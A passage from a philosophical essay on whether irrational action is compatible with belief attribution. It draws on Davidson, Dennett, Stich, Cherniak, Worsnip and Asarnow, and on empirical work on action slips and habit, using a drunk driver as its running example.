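Stout concludes that we can, in principle, discover someone's goals before we know their beliefs. We start with situations where the facts are so plain that anyone even minimally rational would act on them. If the 8.15 train is standing in front of a woman with its doors open, and she gets on, catching it was her goal. Once we know her goals, we can look at what she does when she cannot get any more information. If she runs when the platform is out of sight, she is acting as if the train were still there.

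This resembles Davidson's charity in taking for granted that the woman recognises an open train door in front of her. Stout agrees that there is something right in charity, but denies that it is a special rule for interpreters. A working teleological mechanism gets obvious facts right, because otherwise it would not be a teleological mechanism. He is also stricter than Dennett about which things have such a mechanism. He says that the computers he considers have functions but no purposes, so on his account they have no beliefs either.

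One objection to Stout is that people sometimes act as if something were true without believing it. A soldier trained to treat every rifle as loaded will treat a rifle that way even when he has no opinion about whether it is loaded. Stout answers that there must be some reason for this behaviour, so we can look for a situation where the reason no longer applies. If a bear charged at the soldier, he would not count on the rifle to fire. This seems right, but it shows how much the account depends on what people would do in situations that never arise.

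### The man who went back for the branch

If people have beliefs only because their behaviour is largely rational, it is not obvious how they can ever act irrationally. Many acts we call irrational pose no difficulty. Davidson points out that someone who has never learned that squaring the circle is impossible may quite reasonably attempt it. He also describes once walking into the house next door, thinking it was his own. He found his neighbour's wife there and accepted a drink from her. He noticed that someone had moved the furniture and that much of it was new, but he realised his mistake only when he saw that the room was a mirror image of his own. Until then, he had been inventing stranger and stranger explanations to fit a false belief. Davidson thinks he was irrational, but only because he was violating his own standards for weighing evidence. None of his beliefs was irrational by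 itself.

The hard cases are those in which somebody knowingly goes against his own standards. In "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982), reprinted in the same collection, Davidson adapts an example from Freud. A man walking in a park trips on a branch and, thinking it might hurt somebody, throws it into a hedge. On the tram home he thinks the branch may be sticking out, so he gets off, walks back and puts the branch back where it was on the path. So far he has a good reason for everything he does apart from tripping. But suppose he went back even though he had decided that the danger was not worth the time and trouble, and that all things considered he should stay on the tram.

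Davidson considers two simple explanations. The first, which he calls the Plato Principle, is that no intentional action is irrational from the agent's own point of view, so the man cannot have acted against his judgement. The second, the Medea Principle, is that people act against their judgement only when an alien force overwhelms their will. It is named after the mother who begs her own hand not to kill her children. Neither fits the man in the park. He knew what he thought best, nothing overpowered him, and he had a reason for going back, which was to remove a danger.

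The man is inconsistent in going back because he judges that he should stay on the tram and also accepts what Davidson calls the principle of continence, that people should act on what they judge best, all things considered. Having reasons on both sides is not irrational. In Davidson's view, going back does not contradict the man's judgement either, because that judgement is only about what is best in the light of certain considerations.

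When the man deliberates, his desire to move the branch counts in favour of going back, but he finds the reasons against going stronger. The desire then makes him ignore the principle of continence. It gives him a motive for ignoring the principle, but not a reason to think the principle is wrong. Davidson concludes that one mental state can cause another without being a reason for it. He finds the same pattern in wishful thinking. A young man who wants a well-turned calf may come to believe that he has one. Wanting it gives him a motive for having the belief, but no evidence that it is true.

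Davidson then asks how a desire can work like this. If we describe it only as a physical force, we cannot explain why the act was irrational, any more than if a gust of wind had blown the man back to the park. But if we describe it as a desire, we expect it to explain its effects by being a reason for them. Davidson finds a way out in cases involving two people. Suppose I want you to come into my garden, so I grow a beautiful flower there, and you come in because you want a closer look at it. My desire caused yours, but it was not your reason for coming in, and you may not even have known about it.

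Davidson thinks that a single person's mind must have parts, each more consistent than the whole, and that a state in one part can affect another part without giving it a reason. In the man on the tram, one part contains his judgement that he should stay there and another contains his desire to go back, each with the thoughts that support it. Davidson does not think of the parts as little people, and he allows them to overlap. He puts a boundary wherever one mental state affects another without being a reason for it, which brings his view close to fragmentation.

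Davidson admits that dividing the mind conflicts with the principle of charity. Charity requires us to find people consistent, while dividing their minds lets us accept that they are inconsistent. He says the conflict is a matter of degree, since we can make sense of small lapses against a mostly rational background. If we explain a lapse too well, it turns out to have been rational, and if we attribute too many lapses, we lose the background we need to call any of them irrational. He also accepts that a mental cause that is not a reason need not involve irrationality, as when someone remembers a name by humming a tune.

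### Heil's objection

The philosopher John Heil thinks we can explain such acts without dividing the mind. In a 1989 passage that Amen quotes in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, Heil describes a person who insults Wayne while judging that he should not. According to Heil, the person ranks the desire to insult Wayne low when he considers what he has most reason to do, but the desire is strong enough to move him anyway. Heil also finds Davidson's account needlessly complicated.

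Amen replies that Heil has only described akrasia, not explained how one mind can contain the inconsistency. The man who insults Wayne also accepts the principle of continence, and his intention contradicts it. If his mind were undivided, we would have to attribute an open contradiction to him, and Davidson thinks that anyone who does this has misinterpreted the man. Amen also thinks that the account looks complicated only because Heil misreads it as counting the man's better judgement among the causes of his intention. On Amen's reading, the desire causes the intention from another part of the mind, without acting as a reason for it.

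Amen's reply depends on Davidson's further claim that an intention is itself a judgement in favour of acting. If it is, the man's intention is inconsistent with what the principle requires him to judge. But if intending is not judging, he can accept the principle and fail to live up to it, as many people accept that they should floss every night but don't. In that case there are no contradictory attitudes for a division to keep apart, and Heil's explanation is enough. Even if Davidson is right about intentions, the division explains little by itself, because our only evidence for it is the irrationality it is meant to explain. Davidson himself says we would still want to know how the division arose and how it led to the act.

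### The boy who gave the wrong change

Stich gives a more ordinary example of irrationality. A neighbourhood boy who runs a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change. Stich could make the boy's behaviour rational by supposing that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that he wants to cheat his customers. But Stich's first thought is that the boy is not yet very good at mental arithmetic.

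He directs the example at Dennett's claim that when people do not behave as we predicted, we first look for information they lacked or goals we had overlooked and question their rationality only afterwards. Stich thinks this is false of familiar mistakes, and that Dennett's theory cannot accommodate them. A perfectly rational system believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so it cannot make mistakes in arithmetic. It cannot get muddled either. Stich describes an astronaut who can see an asteroid through the window and knows that its gravity is affecting his craft, but forgets to allow for it when he sets the controls. We immediately understand this explanation of his mistake, although no ideally rational agent could make such a mistake.

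Failures of reasoning are also too common to treat as breakdowns. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, another of Stich's papers, describes a task in which Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird asked 128 university students which cards they needed to see in order to check a simple rule. Only five got it right.

According to Jago (2006), in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, Dennett replies that if the wrong change was a genuine mistake, we should not expect the boy's beliefs and desires to explain it. In *True Believers*, Dennett also says that the intentional stance only begins by assuming perfect rationality, which we then revise downwards as circumstances require. More radically, he thinks that when people seem to deceive themselves or to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs they have.

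Jago accepts Dennett's reply about the boy, but points out that it does not cover every mistake. A chess player may lose because he has no time to look far enough ahead. He had reasons for his move and can state them. Yet Dennett's method would have us predict that he finds the winning moves, since they follow from the rules and the position of the pieces. By the same reasoning, every student who knows the basic rules of logic should do very well in a logic exam. Jago doubts that anyone has explained how to weaken the assumption of perfect rationality in a principled way. Stich quotes Dennett's own misgivings about allowing for a fixed amount of error, which Dennett compares to a rule that a chess game is legal as long as it contains no more than a certain number of illegal moves.

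The boy's beliefs are not hard to identify, though Stich is right that nobody should interpret him as a perfect reasoner. Asked what a quarter is worth, he will say 25 cents, and he gives other customers the right change. He intended to give Stich the right change too, and thought he was doing so. We can say all this because most of what he does with money makes sense, which is what Davidson's version of the view requires. Dennett is right that these beliefs do not explain why the sum came out wrong, but it doesn't follow that there is no fact about what they were. His more radical claim suits someone who, unlike the boy, acts one way half the time and the opposite way the other half.

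Stich proposes that we interpret people by comparing them with ourselves rather than with an ideal. We attribute a belief to someone when his state resembles the one that would lead us to say the same thing. This explains why we can easily interpret someone who is bad at arithmetic, but hardly know what beliefs to attribute to someone who makes mistakes we cannot imagine making. But it also means that a banker who never gets a sum wrong might find the boy harder to interpret than Stich does, although the boy's beliefs are the same. It seems better to keep requiring that people be largely rational, and to use our own mistakes to judge which lapses to expect.

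### Revising the drunk man's beliefs

An interpreter who follows Davidson will first doubt our description of the drunk man. She will look for signs that his belief or his intention has changed, such as a cheerful offer to drive his friends home. If she finds them, there is no clash to explain.

But suppose he has just taken the car keys from a friend who drank less than he did, and mutters as he starts the engine that this is a stupid risk and he ought to take the taxi. The simplest revisions then fail. To make his driving rational, we would have to suppose that he thinks drink affects his friend but not him, and that he doesn't mean what he is muttering. It is more reasonable to accept that he is acting against his own judgement. We can accept this because everything else about him makes sense. He knows which car is his and where he lives, and he can see the danger in other people's driving.

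Stout's account gives a more precise answer if the man is muddled. If he would have to think again about whether drunk driving is dangerous before he could act on that belief, he does not believe it now, whatever he said at the party. But Stout allows that a person can keep a belief and fail to act on it because he is not paying attention to something else. If the man has only lost track of how much he has drunk, he may still believe that driving drunk is dangerous. Stout also allows for akrasia, though he explains it partly as a mistake about one's own standards.

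This depends on how unusual the drive is. If the man drives recklessly once after a party, his other behaviour still makes sense, and we can still attribute beliefs to him because of it. If he also walked into traffic, put his hand on hot stoves and drove to houses where he had never lived, week after week, we would have no grounds for saying that he believed driving drunk was dangerous, or that he intended to get home.

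## The view that one mind can hold states that do not fit

Someone who thinks that beliefs are more than patterns in behaviour can reply that the man may still believe that driving drunk is dangerous, but something keeps the belief from affecting what he does. On this view, beliefs and intentions are real states of a person, and each has its own causes. The man may have come to think drunk driving dangerous at seventeen, when a drunk driver killed his cousin. He may intend to get home safely tonight because his daughter has a swimming lesson in the morning. These causes are unrelated, so nothing guarantees that the belief and the intention will fit each other, or that either will fit what he does at the kerb.

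On this view, drink, fatigue and muddle can interfere with a belief without removing it. A belief about danger normally affects what someone says and concludes, makes them uneasy, and influences which way home they choose. After eight drinks, a man's belief that driving drunk is dangerous may affect only what he says. This is a problem for anyone who defines belief by its effects on action. On a simple version of that definition, given as an example in Schwarz's *On Smithies, Lennon, and Samuels on irrational belief*, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would help satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. A man who wants above all to arrive safely, but drives drunk, seems to lack that disposition, at least that night.

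### The case against any minimum

Davidson and Dennett allow believers to make mistakes, provided they are largely rational. Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, in *Delusions and Madmen*, argue that the concept of belief does not require even minimal rationality. They concentrate on David Lewis, who thought that "belief" gets its meaning from the everyday theory we use to predict one another, much as "gluon" gets its meaning from particle physics. On his view, just as a gluon must do roughly what physicists say gluons do, a belief must do roughly what we ordinarily expect of beliefs, and we expect people to make some sense.

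Smithies and colleagues do not think that ordinary bad reasoning or delusions refute Lewis. People who fail logic puzzles reason well enough elsewhere. People with the Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, and people with the Cotard delusion say that they are dead. These beliefs resist evidence, but patients still use them in some of their reasoning. One Cotard patient visiting South Africa reasoned that, being dead and in a hot place, they must be in hell.

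Smithies and colleagues build their own argument in steps, from real delusions to imaginary ones. Some Capgras patients are hostile to the supposed impostor, while others live contentedly with him or her and show no concern about what has happened to the real husband or wife. All of them assert the delusion with apparent sincerity, but some do little else that fits it. Smithies and colleagues then imagine a patient who does not do even that. Whenever he considers whether his wife is an impostor, he feels utterly convinced that she is, but the conviction rests on no evidence and has no sensible influence on what he infers, does or says. Next they imagine that all his beliefs are like this, and that he is a Martian with no others of his kind. They think that he still has beliefs, because each case is only somewhat more irrational than the one before and it would be arbitrary to pick a point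 at which belief stops.

Lewis accepted that a "madman" could have a belief without its usual causes and effects, as long as the same physical state had those causes and effects in most members of his species. On this view, whether a man believes he is a fool depends partly on what happens in other people's heads, which Lewis admitted was counterintuitive. The view also implies that the solitary Martian has no beliefs.

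According to Smithies and colleagues, the patient's state is a belief because of its link to conviction, not because of its effects. On their view, to believe something is to be disposed to feel convinced of it when one consciously considers whether it is true. We know from experience what conviction feels like, so we can imagine the feeling without its usual consequences, just as we can imagine a pain that does not make anyone wince.

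Whether the drunk man believes that drunk driving is dangerous therefore depends on whether he would feel convinced of it if he thought about it now. If he would, he believes it, even if he drives drunk. But if eight drinks have made the idea seem like fussy nonsense to him, he does not believe it, at least until he sobers up. So even on this account drink can remove a belief, but only by changing how things seem to him, not just what he does.

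Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, also argues against the requirement that minds be largely rational, but without using the example of Martians. Gibson describes a part of the mind, modelled on Freud's id, that fulfils wishes in highly irrational ways. The argument does not depend on Freud being right. If psychologists could even possibly discover such a part, it cannot be true by definition that minds are largely rational.

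### A belief in name only

One reply is that a conviction that guides nothing is not really a belief. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *Mad Belief?*, holds that a belief can arise in any way, however odd, but that someone who believes a thing must be disposed to act, feel and think more or less as people who believe it normally do. He describes deluded patients who have only some of these dispositions as in between believing and not believing.

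Another of his examples is Juliet, a professor who sincerely maintains that all races are equally intelligent but whose spontaneous reactions are consistently racist. He thinks there is no definite answer to whether she believes what she says. Smithies and colleagues object that we could not then explain why she keeps saying it. They think she believes it and also has other beliefs that conflict with it.

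Smithies and colleagues may be right about Juliet, but this does not help with their imaginary patient. We infer from what real Capgras patients say that they believe their delusions, and beliefs lead people to say things. Smithies and colleagues treat the patients' assertions only as evidence of a feeling, so they think the belief would remain without the assertions. Someone who thinks the assertions are evidence of the belief because they are its effects can accept everything Smithies and colleagues say about real patients without accepting that the imaginary patient has the belief.

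The drunk man does not need such an extreme defence. His belief about drunk driving guides him on most other nights, when he takes the bus or drinks lemonade. We can require a belief to have some of its usual effects over the years without requiring it to have them on every occasion.

### Cherniak's middle position

In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) sets a requirement of this moderate kind. He begins with a story in which Sherlock Holmes wants to find a photograph that an opponent has hidden. Holmes has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire", and the opponent runs to the hiding place. Holmes could predict this because he knew that his opponent wanted to keep the photograph and believed that fire would destroy it. If people with those beliefs and desires were no more likely to do one thing than another, this knowledge would not have helped him predict what his opponent would do.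 Cherniak makes this objection to Bertrand Russell's theory that to believe something is to have it in mind with a "feeling of assent". The objection applies equally to the theory that to believe something is to be disposed to feel convinced of it.

Perfect rationality would be no better as a requirement, because nobody would then have any beliefs. Even a creature with the resources of a whole galaxy would have limited time and memory, and could not draw every useful conclusion from what it believed. Cherniak therefore proposes something in between:

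- A person with a given set of beliefs and desires would attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that, according to those beliefs, would tend to satisfy those desires.

The person must also avoid enough of the actions that those beliefs count against. Otherwise someone who acted at random would eventually count as having any beliefs we named. Cherniak derives similar conditions for reasoning. Believers must draw some of the useful conclusions that follow from their beliefs and remove some of the inconsistencies among them. Suppose we say a man believes that the dam above his house will break if it rains, and that it is raining. He can overlook the danger once and still have these beliefs. But if he never drew a useful conclusion from anything, he would have no beliefs.

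"Some" is vague, and Dennett had asked what could guide us in choosing a standard below perfection. Cherniak answers that we rely on what we know about the creature's psychology, such as which inferences it finds easy and which of its beliefs are likely to come to mind together. If a man is thinking both that his landlord will be angry if he plays the trumpet and that he is playing the trumpet, we expect him to realise that his landlord will be angry. If he has not put the two thoughts together, we are much less surprised when he fails to realise this. Cherniak's answer partly meets Jago's complaint that nobody has found a principled way to relax the assumption of perfect rationality. We can use it to predict which lapses a person is likely to have, but not to decide how many he can have before we should stop attributing beliefs to him.

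*Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* (2023) treats beliefs as answers to questions and holds that a minimally rational person who has answered a question has also answered any smaller question contained in it. So a man who believes that he drank eight beers at the party also believes that he drank beer there. Whether it is dangerous for him to drive now is a separate question, and he may have no answer to it even though one follows from things he believes. Helton requires only that a belief be capable of rational revision, and a belief could presumably meet that condition even while the person who holds it is temporarily unable to revise any beliefs.

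Smithies and colleagues would say that Cherniak has shown only what makes beliefs useful to an observer. We can understand rival theories of how the universe began even when we have no evidence to decide between them, and they see no reason to treat theories about someone's mind differently. They add that we can predict behaviour that is not rational at all, as when we expect an embarrassed man to blush. They seem right about what we can conceive. But an observer who wants to know what someone believed on a particular night needs attributions that evidence could count against, and Cherniak's condition makes that possible.

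### Having a belief and having it available

If a person can keep a belief that has no effect on their thought or action, we need to distinguish having a belief from having it available. *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (Cherniak 1983) takes this distinction from the psychology of memory. People store a vast number of beliefs but can think about only a few at once. The usual estimate at the time was about six items, each lasting less than half a minute unless the person repeated it. Stored beliefs are nearly inert, and only the ones a person is thinking about can lead to a conclusion or an action.

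Cherniak's example is Smith, who wants to know whether a petrol tank is empty and holds a lit match near the opening to see inside. Smith knows flames ignite petrol, since he lights bonfires that way. He knows the match is alight, since he would not touch its tip. He does not want to die. Cherniak suggests that Smith is looking for a source of light, so he thinks of the match as one, and what he knows about starting fires never comes to mind.

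It is simpler to say that Smith believed throughout that the match could ignite petrol, but did not think of it, than to say that he lacked the belief at that moment. Cherniak argues that people often act out of line with their beliefs and then in line with them again. If each lapse were a change of mind, we would have to describe people with settled opinions as constantly wavering.

We can say the same of the drunk man if he was muddled. He has had his belief since he was seventeen. It was available to him at the party, when he warned a friend not to drive, but not at the kerb, where he was thinking about the cold and trying to remember where he had parked. So we may have to say that he had beliefs that implied the drive was dangerous but was not in a position to use them. If he had them all in mind and still could not see that the drive was dangerous, it is much harder to say that he believed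 them. Cherniak thinks we rightly demand more rationality of active beliefs than of stored ones, because people can only keep their beliefs in order by thinking about them.

Tumulty (2014), in *Managing Mismatch Between Belief and Behavior*, doubts that there is always a definite answer about what someone believes in such cases. In one example, Frances knows that her friend Harry's birthday is on 13 April and that he cares about it, but she lets the day pass during a stressful spring. If we say that she believed all along that it was his birthday, we have to explain why she did nothing. Tumulty thinks this would force us to attribute some further state to her, such as a judgement that Harry is unimportant, when perhaps she just forgot. On Tumulty's view, it would be better to say that she neither fully believed it nor fully failed to.

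But Cherniak can explain her forgetting without a further state. Frances had stored the belief, but nothing in a week of deadlines brought it to mind. Tumulty's own example supports this explanation. A display of cakes in a bakery might remind Frances of the date, although cakes are no evidence of when Harry was born. Harry's new colleague could not learn the date by looking at the same cakes. This difference makes sense if Frances already has the belief and the colleague does not.

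### Putting the states in full view

Worsnip's *What is (in)coherence?* offers an account of why states that do not fit can exist together but tend not to last. On this account, a set of attitudes is incoherent if having them partly consists in being disposed to give up at least one of them under full transparency. Full transparency means that the person consciously recognises that she has all of the attitudes, without deceiving herself or keeping any in a separate part of her mind. She does not have to recognise that they are incoherent. Just as sugar is soluble even while it is dry, attitudes can be incoherent for years while their owner never considers them together.

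Suppose you intend to tell a friend that her partner is cheating on her. You know that you can only do so by phoning her today, yet you do not intend to phone. This can easily happen if you dread the call and keep yourself busy. But suppose you announce that you intend to tell her, that you can only do so by phoning today, and that you do not intend to phone. Worsnip thinks this would sound like a joke. If you meant it, you would not intend to tell your friend, but only wish that you would. So people can be in incongruent states of the standard kind, but only while something keeps them from being fully aware of those states.

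Preferences can be incoherent in the same way. A philosopher might prefer writing an article to volunteering at a shelter, and volunteering to watching television, but also prefer watching television to writing the article. Davidson doubted that we could ever clearly find such a pattern in someone who had not changed his mind. Worsnip thinks it is easy to imagine if the philosopher compares only two options at a time. Once he considers all three together, he will feel pressure to change one of his preferences.

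Worsnip keeps part of interpretationism. When Tim wants a beer and heads for the fridge, we conclude that he thinks there is beer in it. In doing so, we assume that his attitudes fit together, but not that there is any beer or that he ought to be drinking. Philosophers call this assuming structural rather than substantive rationality. Sullivan-Bissett (2025), in *Irrationality*, illustrates the distinction with contradictory beliefs. We can tell that someone who holds them is irrational without knowing what the beliefs are about.

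Akrasia is harder for Worsnip to explain, because people can be akratic with their judgement clearly in mind. He answers that incoherence comes in degrees. An akratic person has some disposition to make their judgement and intention agree, but it is weak enough for other things to block it.

Some philosophers reject the whole approach. Fink, in *What (in)coherence is not*, objects that it cannot assess every combination of attitudes and that it counts people as incoherent merely for having a single attitude. Fullhart and Martinez, in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, propose that attitudes are coherent, roughly, when they could all fit the world at once. On that account, the drunk man's belief that the drive is dangerous is presumably coherent with his intention to arrive unhurt, since dangerous drives often end safely.

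### Asking him outright

The friend at the car window could ask the man directly whether he is about to do something he thinks is dangerous, instead of announcing the taxi. The man might respond in several ways.

- He says yes, swears, and gets out. He was probably muddled.
- He says no, he has only had a few. Either he has stopped believing that drunk driving is dangerous or he does not think he is drunk. His friend can ask whether someone else who had drunk eight beers should drive.
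- He says yes, but he doesn't care. He has given up the intention to get home safely, or it was never more than a wish.
- He says yes, he knows he ought to take the taxi, and he drives away. He is akratic. If he also thinks that only the taxi will get him home safely, Worsnip would doubt that he still intends to get home safely.
- He mumbles "dangerous, yeah" and goes on feeling for the ignition. He may not have considered the question at all, in which case his answer shows very little.

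A "no" is especially hard to interpret because the question, like the news of the taxi, may have changed his mind. Worsnip's account implies that a man with incoherent attitudes will tend to give one up when he sees them together, but it doesn't predict which one. This man may have found it easier to drop his belief than to get out. We need other evidence of what he thought before the question, such as whether he hesitated with the key in his hand.

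### Whether anything could count against a hidden belief

Defenders of this view can always say that the man had the belief but that it was hidden. The most extreme version of the view seems impossible to test. Nothing the imaginary Capgras patient says or does could show that he lacks his conviction, because it does not affect his words or actions in any way we could recognise.

Worsnip also protects his general claim from counterexamples. Some philosophers hold that there are true contradictions, and one of them might report that she knowingly believes both a claim and its denial. Worsnip replies that we do not have to accept her report, since on any theory of belief some people will misdescribe their own beliefs. That is fair, but it means no such report could refute him. He accepts that he is saying how to interpret the evidence rather than predicting what it will be.

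Cherniak takes a similar position on experiments by the psychologist W. J. McGuire. McGuire looked for a "Socratic effect", in which merely asking people to state their beliefs on related matters makes those beliefs more consistent. Cherniak thinks this is more than an empirical finding about humans, because if thinking about several beliefs together did not make a creature any better at noticing inconsistencies, its stored beliefs would become too disordered to count as beliefs.

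It is easier to test whether a particular person has a particular belief. Frances needed only a reminder, while Harry's colleague needed information. Similarly, if the drunk man has the belief but does not have it available, seeing an ambulance may be enough to stop him, although he learns nothing new about alcohol from it. If he wakes the next morning appalled at what he did, having learned nothing overnight, it is simpler to suppose that he had the belief all along than that he lost it at midnight and recovered it in his sleep. But if he wakes up pleased with his driving and keeps driving home drunk despite reminders, we should stop saying that he believes it is dangerous.

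## The view that control fails, and the evidence from slips, drink and fatigue

On the fourth view, a belief can fail to control what a person does even when he has it clearly in mind and nothing is wrong with his beliefs or intentions. The man believes that driving drunk is dangerous and intends to take the taxi. These attitudes are consistent, but he drives anyway. An observer who tries to infer his beliefs from this act will get them wrong even if she knows what he intended, because his beliefs about how to carry out his intention did not produce the act.

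Philosophers have supported this view with examples of people who lie in bed or act out of habit. Psychologists have tested related ideas on rats, drinkers and people who have gone a night without sleep. Their results support the view for some lapses, but fewer than one might expect.

### Staying in bed

In *On Not Getting Out of Bed*, Asarnow describes someone who wakes up late and decides to get up at once. She keeps this intention throughout, knows she has it, and is able to get up, but she is lazy and goes on lying there for a while. Asarnow calls this execution failure. It differs from the kind of procrastination in which a person intends to get up at some point rather than at once, and from absent-mindedness, in which she loses track of her intention.

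It is hard to find any two of her attitudes that clash.

- She thinks she ought to get up now, and she intends to, so her judgement and her intention agree.
- She thinks of getting up as something she can simply do, without doing anything else first. So there is no step that she believes necessary and fails to intend.
- She wants to stay in bed but has not decided to, so she does not have two intentions that conflict.
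- She has not dropped her intention because of temptation. She has it the whole time.

If she stays in bed intentionally, she is akratic in Davidson's sense, since she is doing what she judges to be worse. But this conflict between her judgement and her behaviour is a puzzle for mentalists, who think that how rational a person is depends only on what is going on in her mind. Whether she is lying down or standing up is a fact about the rest of her body. Aristotelians who think that practical reasoning ends in an action can just say that her reasoning is incomplete.

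John Broome denies that the case is possible. He thinks an intention is a kind of disposition, and that anything disposed to do something does it unless something prevents it. Nothing is preventing her from getting up, so she cannot intend to. Asarnow replies that dispositions can fail to show themselves. A fragile glass that falls on a pillow does not break, but it is still fragile, and her desire to stay in bed may block her intention in the same way. Some philosophers would object that only outside things can block a disposition like this, and her desire is part of her. Asarnow answers that this restriction, combined with Broome's account of intention, would also make it impossible to intend two things that one knows one cannot do together. People do sometimes have such intentions, though it is irrational.

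Asarnow's reply seems right for someone who lies in bed for ten minutes. If she were still in bed at four every afternoon, we would have more reason to agree with Broome that she only wished she intended to get up.

Asarnow considers six explanations of what makes her irrational. On two of them, her attitudes conflict after all. One is that it may be irrational to intend one thing while having a stronger desire for something incompatible with it, but many philosophers think rational requirements apply to beliefs and intentions and not to desires. The other is that perhaps she also intends to stay in bed, which would follow if she stays there intentionally and people intend everything they do intentionally. Bratman's video game example counts against the latter assumption. A player who knows he cannot hit both targets may intend only to hit one or the other, yet hit the first one intentionally.

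Two more explanations are about trying. Some philosophers think that every bodily movement begins with a mental act of willing it. On this view, she is irrational because she has not willed herself to get up, whereas a man who does not know that his leg is paralysed wills it to move and is not irrational when it stays still. But if willing merely disposes the body to move, a strong desire could block that disposition too. Garrett Cullity suggests that she is irrational because she does not believe that she is getting up or trying to. Asarnow objects that if she wrongly believed she was getting up, her intention would still fail to control her conduct.

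A fifth proposal is that there is a special kind of intention that people have only while they are doing what they intend. Asarnow doubts that mentalists can use it. The sixth, which comes closest to the view that control fails, is that intentions have a function that includes producing action, and the agent's intention is not performing it. Asarnow thinks this is one of the more plausible proposals, along with willing and the second intention, but worries that it explains little. It may also fail to satisfy mentalists if an intention performs its function only when the brain sends signals towards the muscles.

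Whichever explanation is correct, an observer would be wrong to conclude that she believed there was no hurry. But she fails by doing nothing, whereas the drunk man has to find his keys, unlock the car and steer it out of a parking space. Execution failure could explain why he did not walk to the taxi, but not why he took all the steps needed to drive instead.

### An officer reaches for the wrong weapon

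In a slip, skilled behaviour can go against the agent's intention. On 1 January 2009 a police officer, Johannes Mehserle, shot and killed Oscar Grant on a railway platform in Oakland, California. Mehserle had warned Grant that he would use his taser, and said afterwards that he had meant to. The prosecution thought that he could not reasonably have confused the two weapons, because he wore the gun on his right side and the taser on his left, and they felt different in the hand. He was convicted of manslaughter. Amaya, in *Out of Habit*, treats the shooting as a slip, though he relies on the court record and accepts that the truth about Mehserle's state of mind may be somewhat different.

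On this account, Mehserle intended to use the taser and knew where it was. He drew the gun because he had practised drawing from his right side for many hours. He had trained with the taser for ten hours and had not been allowed to wear his gun while doing so. Amaya concludes that a person can act with an intention without being guided by beliefs about how to carry it out. If so, the first of the four views needs at least some qualification.

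One could resist this conclusion by saying that the habit merely interfered with what Mehserle was doing. Reading can interfere in this way when psychologists show people the name of one colour printed in another. Asked to name the colour of the print, people often read the word by mistake. Amaya thinks that Mehserle's habit was instead serving his intention. Mehserle moved back from Grant, as one should before firing a taser, and he pulled the trigger only once, although police learn to fire a gun two or three times. He showed no sign of reaching for his left side at the same time.

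One could also say that Mehserle briefly believed his taser was on his right. Amaya answers that a belief combines with a person's other beliefs to produce many kinds of behaviour. Mehserle knew he had to draw the taser across his body, so if he had thought it was on his right, he might have reached for it with his left hand. Slips do not usually produce new behaviour of this kind; people slip into the actions they have practised most.

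This argument is not decisive about a single slip, because a belief lasting two seconds would hardly have had time to affect anything else. It is stronger about slips in general. If momentary false beliefs caused them, we would need to explain why those beliefs so regularly favour the most practised action. If the explanation is that practice causes the beliefs, then practice is enough to explain the action and we have no reason to add the belief.

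Amaya also does not think that Mehserle had a false belief stored apart from his true ones. People tend to reconcile separately stored beliefs when they get the right information, but information does little to prevent slips. The officers' instructors had explicitly warned them about confusing the two weapons. Retraining or a physical barrier works better than information. Once a person notices a slip, though, he does not need anyone to explain what was wrong with it.

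Slips therefore support the view that control fails. In an earlier paper, "Slips" (2013), Amaya argued that they are also exceptions to the idea that people's intentional actions reveal their preferences. But we can still infer something from them. The habit explains only why Mehserle drew the wrong weapon. He presumably thought that drawing a weapon would help him to subdue Grant, even if he never thought that drawing the gun would.

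### Diaries of slips

Slips are difficult to observe in a laboratory because people pay more attention to what they are doing when they know a psychologist is watching. Clark (2007), in *Inducing Slips of Action*, describes two studies in which the psychologist James Reason asked people to keep diaries instead. In the first, 35 volunteers recorded 433 incidents in which they did something other than what they intended, or about 12 each. In the second, 63 volunteers also described their mental and physical state and what was going on around them.

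Slips were most frequent in highly practised activities, which many of the volunteers said they had been doing largely automatically. People repeated a step, left one out, used the wrong object, or added a step from another routine. Most slips happened when the person had to decide how to go on. Slips were also most frequent just before noon and between five and seven in the evening, which Reason connected with how busy people were. People may simply do more things at those times and so have more chances to slip. Diaries also miss slips that people do not notice.

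Matthew Botvinick and Lauren Bylsma asked people to make fifty cups of coffee and occasionally interrupted them, to test when interruptions cause the most errors. On Reason's account, one might expect more errors after an interruption near the end of a step, just before the next decision. But according to Clark, interruptions in the middle of a step caused more errors. Botvinick and Bylsma concluded that people keep a running record of the task in mind, which an interruption can disturb at any point. This makes some slips harder to diagnose. Someone who puts sugar in her coffee twice may have lost control of a routine, or she may have believed, the second time, that she had not added any yet.

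Clark deliberately induced slips in thirty students. The students learned a sequence of hand movements by following arrows, and Clark then changed some of the arrows. They often made the movement they had learned instead of following the new arrow, especially when the change required them to move somewhere else. Students who slipped more also reported more lapses of attention in daily life.

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined about 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. He thinks an intention activates a set of smaller routines, each of which starts when the right conditions arise. Suppose a man means to stop at the fish shop on his way home from work. Most of the route is his usual one, so getting to the shop depends on an extra routine that has to start at a particular turning. If that routine is not active enough when he gets there, he drives straight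 home. Norman divides slips into three groups, according to whether the error is in forming the intention, activating the routines, or triggering them.

Some of the slips in the first group do not involve a failure of control. In one of Norman's examples, a person using a text editor tries to insert the word "edit" into a manuscript while the program is waiting for commands. The program treats the letters as commands and destroys the manuscript. The person typed the letters they meant to type, and did so because they wrongly believed the program was ready for text. We can infer that belief in the ordinary way.

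The other two groups fit the fourth view better, though they also include people who forget what they intended and carry on with what they were doing. William James, whom Norman quotes, described absent-minded people who go to their bedroom to dress for dinner, take off one garment after another, and get into bed. They have not decided to skip dinner, but if we found them in bed, we might not be able to tell whether they still intended to go.

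### Pressing for food that nobody wants

Dickinson and Balleine's experiment with rats and sugar solution used a form of outcome devaluation, which tests whether an action depends on wanting its outcome. Instead of making the rat ill, experimenters can devalue the food by letting the rat eat as much as it likes. In the usual version, the lever delivers nothing during the test, so the rat cannot learn anything new from pressing. If the rat was pressing to get the food, and has already had a chance to discover that it no longer wants that food, it should now press less. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that moderately trained rats press less, but extensively trained rats keep pressing.

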